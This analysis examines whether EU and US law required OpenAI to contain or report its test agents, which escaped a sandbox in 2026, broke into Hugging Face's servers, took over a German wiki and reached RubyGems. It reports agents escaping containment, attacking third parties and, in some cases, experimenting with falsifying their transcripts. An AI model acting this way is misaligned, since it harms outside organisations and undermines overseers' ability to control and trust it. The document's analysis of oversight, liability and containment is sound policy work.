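The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI was trying to run a simulation, so its test does not seem to fit this definition, although the test arguably moved into the real world once the agents escaped and attacked a real company. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the provision applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test.

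The Commission takes a much broader view of the Act. It told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 partly supports this, since it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the Commission's reading is harder to apply to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release than to a model that the company eventually sells. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product enters the market.

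A company can also bring a model within the Act without selling it directly. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The Act could cover, for example, an unreleased model that a developer uses to run part of its service for European customers, but it probably would not cover one that the company is only testing. "Putting into service" for a company's own use means use in the EU, which may exclude work in a Californian laboratory.

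The most convincing reply is that the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, and the other model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, may already have been released. Arnold and Llerena describe only the research model as unreleased, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was available. If it was on sale in the EU by July, the exemption no longer covered tests of it, and OpenAI had the duties of a provider when agents running on it joined the attack. OpenAI could answer that the research model carried out most of the attack. But Article 3(49) includes harm that a system causes indirectly, and nothing in it suggests that the system must be the main cause.

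On that argument, the Act covered the attack partly by luck. If OpenAI had tested only the research model, the same break-in would probably have been exempt. A company could reduce its reporting duties by testing its most dangerous models before release and never selling them.

OpenAI had promised in the Code to report serious cyberattacks involving its models, and this attack seems clearly serious enough. It is less clear whether the Act itself required a report. The model was probably within the Act's scope because of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the harm is hard to match to those listed in the Act.

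### The German wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this on 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode. According to Hennis, Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do. The Commission did not say when it received the report or which provision the report came under.

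The wiki incident probably did not have to be reported. Hennis finds that none of the four kinds of harm obviously fits a dormant wiki filling up with messages from agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that nothing was stolen, and that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without a concrete consequence. The incident might have counted as a cybersecurity breach if the agents had defeated the site's access controls, but editing a public wiki would not.

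OpenAI may have had good reasons to file anyway. It had just said publicly that such incidents called for more transparency, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Filing also carried less risk because the Code does not treat a report as an admission. But without the filing date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the event promptly or only after the press asked. OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before Reuters reported on it, so if the event was a serious incident and the company waited for press questions, the report was very late. If it reported promptly, it deserves more credit than it received.

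In another case, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository for software written in the Ruby programming language. OpenAI did not file a formal report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Soares says the Act required a report, while Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

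OpenAI reported a wiki takeover that caused no demonstrated harm but did not formally report an escape involving a repository that many programmers depend on. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the definition is so vague that the AI Office has little basis for objecting to the company's choice.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce any of these duties when the agents attacked Hugging Face, because its enforcement powers began about three weeks later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

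A recall would do little about a research model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests covered security, independent outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

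Press accounts differ on what the Office has done since. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fischer and Presta write that the Office opened an investigation. Constantin describes only one concrete step, a set of information requests. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and so sent the requests.

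*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, reports that the Commission later asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also describes an open letter that urges the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. By then, there was no public sign that the Commission had opened a formal proceeding against either company. It is fair to call this an "investigation" in the everyday sense, but the word should not be taken to mean that the Commission has charged anyone with a breach.

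The possible fines are far larger than California's. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

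The Commission would also have to show that the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. That would be difficult in a case like RubyGems, because a company could argue that its reading of an unclear definition was reasonable. A company facing a fine over a report due in July 2026 could also argue that the Commission had no power to impose fines then.

Information requests avoid part of this difficulty because the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, without proving that the underlying event was a serious incident. The Commission can now question OpenAI and Anthropic and penalise a false answer, which California's emergency office cannot do. A company might still argue that the research exemption protects it from questions about an unreleased model. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also launched tools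 for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it can learn of events that companies have decided not to report.

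## Whether any law requires companies to contain their AI

No AI statute in force in the United States or the European Union specifies how a frontier developer must isolate an agent during a test, and none makes an escape an offence in itself. The statutes mostly require a company to write a plan for managing severe risks and to follow it. European law adds general duties to reduce risks and secure the model. Whether these requirements amount to a duty of containment depends on what the company commits to in its plan and who can check its compliance.

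### Technique, result or plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of regulation. A technology-based law prescribes the equipment or method a firm must use. A performance-based law prescribes the result and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation requires the firm to make its own plan for meeting a public goal. In food safety, one of the paper's cases, a factory typically has to work out where contamination could enter its production line, set limits at those points and keep records showing that it stayed within them.

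A technology-based containment law might forbid hacking tests on any computer with a route to the public internet. An inspector could check this beforehand by reading the network settings and trying to connect from inside the sandbox. But how well the rule worked would depend on how much lawmakers knew about the ways agents escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet, in a test environment that an inspector with a checklist might have approved.

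A performance-based law might forbid any unauthorised connection between a test agent and an outside system. Inspectors could enforce it without assessing the sandbox's design, but they would need evidence of whether a connection had happened, which can be hard to get. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack experimented with falsifying their transcripts. The law would also apply only after an escape, which is too late if the escape causes a catastrophe.

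Under a management-based law, the developer would write a containment plan that specifies who approves a test, what isolates the agent and what triggers a shutdown. An inspector could check the records against the plan to see whether the right person approved the test and whether staff stopped the run when the trigger occurred. The inspector could not easily judge whether the plan itself was good enough unless the law supplied a standard.

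Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation suits industries whose firms differ too much for a single method and whose results the government cannot easily measure. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds, since companies hold much of the technical expertise. But Coglianese and Lazer also warn that regulators have to intervene at several stages of a firm's work, and that "good management" is an ambiguous goal. If the regulator is passive, such a law is close to self-regulation.

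### What SB 53 makes a company plan for

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. The subject closest to containment is catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. California's planning requirement therefore covers unreleased models, whereas the EU's AI Act may not cover them.

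The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer need not plan for an agent that fills a wiki with messages. But a sandbox that would prevent a catastrophe should also prevent most smaller escapes. The Act's more serious weakness is that it sets no minimum quality for the plan. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company can also weaken its framework later without any official's approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

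The duty to comply with one's own framework can therefore penalise the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises to stop any test within 30 minutes of a serious alert, and another promises to respond "as appropriate". If agents escape at both companies and each takes five and a half hours to begin stopping the run, as OpenAI did on 19 July, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second has a decent defence. Lawyers reviewing a draft framework would probably recommend the vaguer promise for this reason.

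The legislature recognised that plans might not be enough. One of the Act's opening findings states that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But none of the operative sections imposes a general duty of care.

The penalty for breaching a framework is the same as for failing to report an incident, up to $1 million. The penalty clause provides only for money, so the Attorney General cannot use it to make a company rebuild a sandbox. A large developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, although the Act excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

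Someone has to discover the breach first, and an earlier version of the bill would have helped by requiring annual outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* explains that these audits were to begin in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Without them, the state depends a good deal on insiders. Employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation of the Act to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel and share what they report with its officers and directors every quarter. An engineer who configures test networks but isn't responsible for managing those risks might not qualify for the Act's protection, although California's general whistleblower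 law still applies.

### What the EU requires

As written, Article 55 of the AI Act requires more than SB 53. Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty to mitigate does not depend on what the company has promised, so a provider that followed its own plan could still break the law if the plan was inadequate.

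However, no court has yet applied the standards "adequate" and "mitigate" to an escaped agent. The cybersecurity duty also mostly doesn't cover containment, since it is meant to protect the model from thieves and saboteurs rather than to protect other people from the model. A laboratory could guard its weights extremely well and still give a test agent a route into someone else's server.

The Code of Practice adds some detail for companies that sign it. Like SB 53, it requires them to write a safety framework, but they must give this one to the AI Office. The risks every signatory must assess include loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories also commit to safety measures throughout a model's life.

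The Code's security appendix comes closest to prescribing a containment technique. It treats the model as a possible insider threat that might copy out its own weights or commit sabotage, and it lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines, among the protections. A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. An inspector from the AI Office could therefore ask a company to show its sandbox or explain what it uses instead. This gives the AI Office a better starting point than California's officials have, but only if the Act covers the model being tested.

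### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how hard it can be to turn a company's own words into a legal duty. The April 2025 version rates models by their skill in areas that include cybersecurity. Before release, a model rated "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also promised protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of such a model. A model rated "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI can revise the framework, so a court would have to look at the wording in force in July 2026.

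Under that wording, it is arguable but far from certain that the Hugging Face attack involved a breach. The attack involved about 700 agents, which looks large-scale, and some protections plainly failed. OpenAI could answer that an evaluation is not internal deployment, and that the attack came nowhere near the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The strongest reply is that a safeguard can be inadequate even if luck prevented severe harm. But the word "sufficiently" leaves that judgement largely to OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group.

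OpenAI had already faced a dispute over the same part of its framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the promised protections against misalignment, Fortune reported. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals independently for extended periods, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a company that writes an ambiguous promise can later tell the regulator which meaning it intended.

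The Attorney General would need internal evidence to do more than argue about the framework's wording, and some may exist. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times saw emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, and reported that the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack. The emails could help prove a breach if OpenAI had promised particular checks in the framework then in force, but if it had promised only sufficient safeguards, they would suggest carelessness, which SB 53 does not penalise by itself.

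Europe's AI Office could pursue the same question with stronger powers, because it can order a company to reduce a risk without first proving that the company broke a promise.

### The stronger bill that California rejected

SB 53 is State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to an analysis of the bill before its final amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to create good governance programs before training.

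Several duties in the final bill bear directly on containment. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it, build the ability to shut it down fully and promptly, and write a safety protocol describing when the developer would do so. Before releasing the model or using it for more than training and reasonable evaluation, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

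The penalties were also much larger than SB 53's. For a violation that harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $50 million, 50 times SB 53's maximum.

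Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, and he did so on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom accepted that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, and he worried about holding back innovation.

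Later events give some support to Newsom's point about model size, since Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted the false murder tip in Philadelphia. But the law he signed a year later uses the same 10^26 threshold. His complaint about high-risk settings looks weaker, because several of the worst failures of 2026 happened during testing, before companies had put the models to any use a regulator could classify.

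Wiener now says that choosing the narrower law was a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. He is probably right that SB 1047 would have given the state stronger grounds to act. Its reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The developer would have had 72 hours to report. Officials could still have argued about whether the risk had increased, but nobody would have had to prove deception or wait for an injury.

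It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. OpenAI could already stop its evaluation, but after the alert of 27 June its on-call staff advised that this was unnecessary, so the main problem was the decision not to stop. A written shutdown trigger might have changed that decision, and an auditor might have noticed if the trigger was too weak. The duty of reasonable care would have helped less, because it concerned critical harm and mostly applied to uses beyond training and evaluation. OpenAI would have argued that its agents were in an evaluation, though the word "reasonable" would have given a court some room to disagree, especially once staff had seen agents on the internet.

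### The federal practices

The US government has since described good containment in some detail, but only as advice. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten practices under the headings prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for AI tests.

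Its technical controls include the basic measures of containment, such as single-use infrastructure, network allowlists and limited permissions. Others correspond closely to what went wrong in 2026:

- confine communication between agents to the intended channels
- find and restrict the places where agents could leave material for later, or make copies of a model's weights
- assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and software flaws
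- build ways to block or terminate agents quickly, with a policy that says which events trigger them

The controls on communication would have applied to the message board that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used. Another practice is for companies to verify and strengthen containment before they resume an agent's work. OpenAI had made some fixes before it resumed its evaluations on 7 July, so it might have said that it was following this practice, but the agents escaped again within a day. An outside check would have been useful when the evaluations resumed.

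Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then take a more personal part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Some critics think that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few small nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't hire established incident response firms. An incident response firm knows how to trace an intruder through a network, but it may have little experience of judging why a model behaved as it did.

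Under the guidance, companies should also have both people and AI systems test their controls before relying on them. They should use AI for this only where an agent that went out of bounds could not harm critical systems. This restriction is sensible because an agent instructed to attack a sandbox might breach it.

NIST, NSA and CISA mostly recommend techniques and leave many decisions to the company, including how to score an incident's severity. No one can enforce these practices directly, but California's SB 53 can make them binding indirectly. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards and best practices. If a company writes there that it will route all test traffic through a monitored gateway, as the agencies recommend, it must do so or face a penalty. A company can avoid this by describing its approach in looser terms, so the practices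 bind only companies that choose to commit to them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks before the guidance, President Trump hosted the heads of major AI companies at the White House. That day he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of safeguards: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to track their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An independent board committee is supposed to review internal reports on how the controls are working.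 This review could matter, because a committee that received such reports in June might have asked why OpenAI's agents had a message board.

The promise about hacking is the closest the Accord comes to a performance-based rule, but the government announced no way to enforce it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Asked about bad actors, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with them. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act if a company's public promises prove false. The Accord's requirements for assessments are broad, and it also gives auditors no regulator to report failures to.

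Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the Accord was "a start". For now it stands in for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

### Proposals for a binding duty

A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026 would replace plans with a general standard. AI developers would have a duty of care to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users when they design, develop and operate their products. Unlike SB 53, the draft would let someone challenge a poor plan even if the company had followed it. A developer that had already seen its agents escape would also find it hard to argue that harm from another escape was unforeseeable.

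But the word "users" is poorly suited to containment. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's test agents when the agents broke in, and neither were Services Australia or the editors of the German wiki. Blackburn's proposal predates these incidents and reflects an older worry about how chatbots affect the people who talk to them. A duty of care written for containment would have to protect third parties and apply during testing.

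OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for stronger industry standards and proposes that governments require developers to secure the systems they control. The same requirement would apply to companies that host models, businesses that offer AI products, and users. This has some merit because better-defended networks are harder for any agent to enter, but it would also spread responsibility to organisations like Hugging Face, the victim. A law on containment would need to state explicitly that companies must keep their agents out of other people's systems, which is a different duty from securing their own.

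In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants Congress to require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators who work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

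Much of this outline is still management-based, but it would supply the active regulator that such laws need. An evaluator inside OpenAI in late June could have seen the alert and questioned the decision to continue, without waiting for the company to decide it had an incident to report. The power to block training would give the company a reason to answer properly. The effect on containment would depend on whether evaluators could inspect test environments as well as finished models. It would also depend on whether anyone had authority to stop a dangerous evaluation, since blocking a training run would not by itself stop a test of an existing model.

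Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company drafts the rules. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor might not be able to afford, and a mandatory wait could protect whoever is ahead. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would reduce the burden on small companies, but not on a well-funded newcomer that had just crossed it. Congress could also let an agency choose the evaluators and set their terms, so that Anthropic and its largest rivals would not control who inspects them.

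## Who is liable under general law when an AI system breaks out

A company with no specific duty to contain its agents may still have to pay for the damage they do. Laws on hacking, negligence and misleading advertising predate AI agents but apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else. Fischer and Presta think these laws seldom help after a breakout, writing that for the most part "the companies bear no responsibility". California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, evidently disagrees, because he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. No court appears to have ruled yet on the merits of his suit or the earlier private ones.

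### Criminal law and whose intent counts

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its most basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. The agents that entered Hugging Face's servers had no authorisation and downloaded private code, so the difficulty is whether the access was intentional. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) is certain that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intruder. Prosecutors had charged nobody by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

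An AI agent cannot be a defendant. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that an agent cannot violate hacking law but its operator might, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). A prosecutor therefore has to find a human with the necessary state of mind. Under federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an engineer had told an agent to break into Hugging Face, both the engineer and OpenAI could be guilty, since people can commit crimes through a machine. But there is no public evidence that anyone did. Courts have sometimes attributed the combined knowledge of different employees to a company, but they are much more reluctant to attribute to it an intention that no single employee had.

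The CFAA has an offence of recklessly causing damage, meaning causing it while consciously ignoring a serious risk, but the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the basic offence, partly to protect people who carelessly enter someone else's files.

Merken and Scarcella write that the Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed an autonomous system's crime. Under the CFAA, arguing knowledge is more likely to succeed than arguing recklessness, because criminal law often treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain. If a manager had read the alert of 27 June, concluded that agents would almost certainly enter another company's servers, and let the test continue because the results were due, a prosecutor could plausibly call that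 intentional. If the manager thought the sandbox would probably hold, the decision was careless or at worst reckless. OpenAI's repairs before it resumed the evaluations on 7 July suggest that its staff hoped to keep the agents in.

A defendant who deliberately avoids learning the truth can also count as knowing it. But the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken active steps to avoid confirming it, so failing to investigate an alert is not enough. Prosecution is therefore easier if the defendant knew of earlier escapes, but still difficult. Legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, Associated Press, 2026).

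Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". In Britain, where the hacking statute dates from 1990, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause cyber harm should be an offence. A recklessness offence would fit a company that had seen its agents escape and carried on. A negligence offence would be harsher, since it could punish engineers for an honest mistake in a network setting.

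Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA. They usually must have lost at least $5,000 in a year, which can include the cost of investigating a break-in. But they too must prove intentional access, and the Act bars civil claims for negligently designed software.

### Negligence on the Hugging Face facts

Negligence is a more promising claim because it does not require intent. The victim must show that the company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates. Hugging Face has not sued, but its case would probably be the clearest of those known so far.

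In California, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it owed no duty to a company that had nothing to do with the test. Courts there presume that everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others, and they make exceptions only for clear policy reasons. OpenAI also created the danger, which puts it in a worse position than someone who merely failed to help.

To prove breach, Hugging Face would have to show that a reasonable developer would have taken more precautions. Evaluators normally run such tests without the classifiers that block hacking, so their absence is weak evidence of carelessness, but it makes a secure sandbox more important. Fifteen state attorneys general criticised the sandbox in a letter to OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, OpenAI had never confirmed that its "isolated" environment was sealed.

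OpenAI also knew something about how agents behave on this benchmark. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May, which had OpenAI employees among its sixteen authors. In its tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because the model used a different vulnerability from the one assigned. This shows that agents often ignore the intended route to a goal, but not that they will leave a sandbox. OpenAI's sightings of agents on the internet in May are better evidence of breach.

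*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to California's suit by saying it was being singled out for a problem every major laboratory faces. Following common practice helps a defendant in a negligence case but does not rule out liability. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of their competitors did not carry them either, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

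Causation looks straightforward if stopping the evaluation after the June alert would have prevented the attack. OpenAI might argue that the agents' unexpected choices broke the causal chain between its conduct and the harm. Unexpected acts sometimes do, but rarely when the risk of such acts is what made the defendant's conduct careless. OpenAI could more plausibly blame part of the loss on Hugging Face, since the agents allegedly began with leaked Hugging Face credentials. If a jury assigned Hugging Face 20% of the fault, Hugging Face would recover 80% of its damages.

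The main obstacle to a negligence claim is the type of damage. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack, replace credentials and repair its systems, and courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that running hostile code on 41 of its servers interfered with its property, but it is uncertain whether a court would count that as damage. The hacking statutes clearly cover clean-up costs but, unlike negligence, require intent or knowledge.

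### When a precaution is worth its cost

Courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank, Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the expected loss it would prevent.

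Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could rebuild its sandbox and have outsiders attack it before resuming a hacking test. The work and the delay would cost $2 million. A break-in at another company would cause $15 million in losses. Earlier alerts then change the estimate of how likely an escape is:

| | Before any alert | After two alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in without the precaution | 10% | 40% |
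| Chance of a break-in with the precaution | 2% | 10% |
| Expected loss prevented | 8% × $15 million = $1.2 million | 30% × $15 million = $4.5 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 million | $2 million |

The developer can reasonably skip the precaution before any alert, but skipping it after two alerts is negligent because a loss now looks more probable, even though the cost of the precaution and the size of the possible loss have not changed. OpenAI could argue that its fixes in early July had brought the probability back down, and a court would then have to decide how much to trust those fixes.

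Much of the burden of containing an AI system is delay. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* notes that OpenAI explicitly accepted slower research when it added new controls to its infrastructure. A court would weigh that delay, but it would also have to weigh harm to outsiders, which a research team with a deadline may be tempted to ignore.

Each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee for the whole industry. After July 2026, every frontier developer knew that agents could leave a hacking test and attack a real company. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those episodes may have been trivial, but a company with that record could hardly argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

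### Why the threat of damages may not deter

A developer deciding how much to spend on containment may consider what it will probably have to pay in damages, which can be far less than the harm it risks causing. Suppose, in the example after two alerts, that courts would compensate only $3 million of the $15 million loss and that victims discover half of such break-ins. The precaution would then prevent $4.5 million in expected harm but cut the developer's expected damages by only $450,000, so a developer worried only about lawsuits would not spend the $2 million it costs.

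One problem, as the Medicare case showed, is that victims may never learn of an intrusion. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Without those warnings, many of them might never have had a reason to call a lawyer. Even victims who know of an intrusion may find that a small loss isn't worth a lawsuit. Punitive damages can make up for some of this, but a plaintiff in California needs clear and convincing evidence of something like conscious disregard for others' safety, and must connect it to the company's senior people.

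Very large losses also weaken deterrence, because a company cannot pay more than it has. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Because there may not be enough money to pay damages, they are a poor tool for preventing the catastrophes SB 53 mainly addresses.

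### Product liability

Under strict liability, a company would be liable however careful it had been. In Tucker's report, Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who did not lock the cage. The law is stricter than this comparison suggests, because a tiger's owner is generally liable even if the cage had a good lock. A court could in principle treat a hacking test with the safeguards off as an abnormally dangerous activity and impose strict liability, but that would be a considerable step.

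Product liability is the more familiar kind of strict liability. In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, although claims about bad design often depend on whether a safer design was reasonable. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. The state of Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, which concerns ChatGPT and predates the Hugging Face attack, also includes a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

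Even if software is a product, product liability is harder to apply to a model under test, because it covers goods that a business supplies to others and OpenAI never intended to supply its research model to anyone. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed is the same product as the version customers use. Bystanders can sue over defective products, so Hugging Face would not need to be a customer, but it would again have trouble recovering a purely financial loss.

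The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If a released agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner will have a much easier claim than before.

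Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, even if the attack had happened after that date, because only natural persons can. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, but not for damage to property or data used only for professional purposes. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product that it neither marketed nor put into service, which protects developers in most internal tests. If an escaped agent wiped a volunteer's wiki, the volunteer might have a loss that the directive covers and still have no claim, because the developer had not marketed the agent or put it into service.

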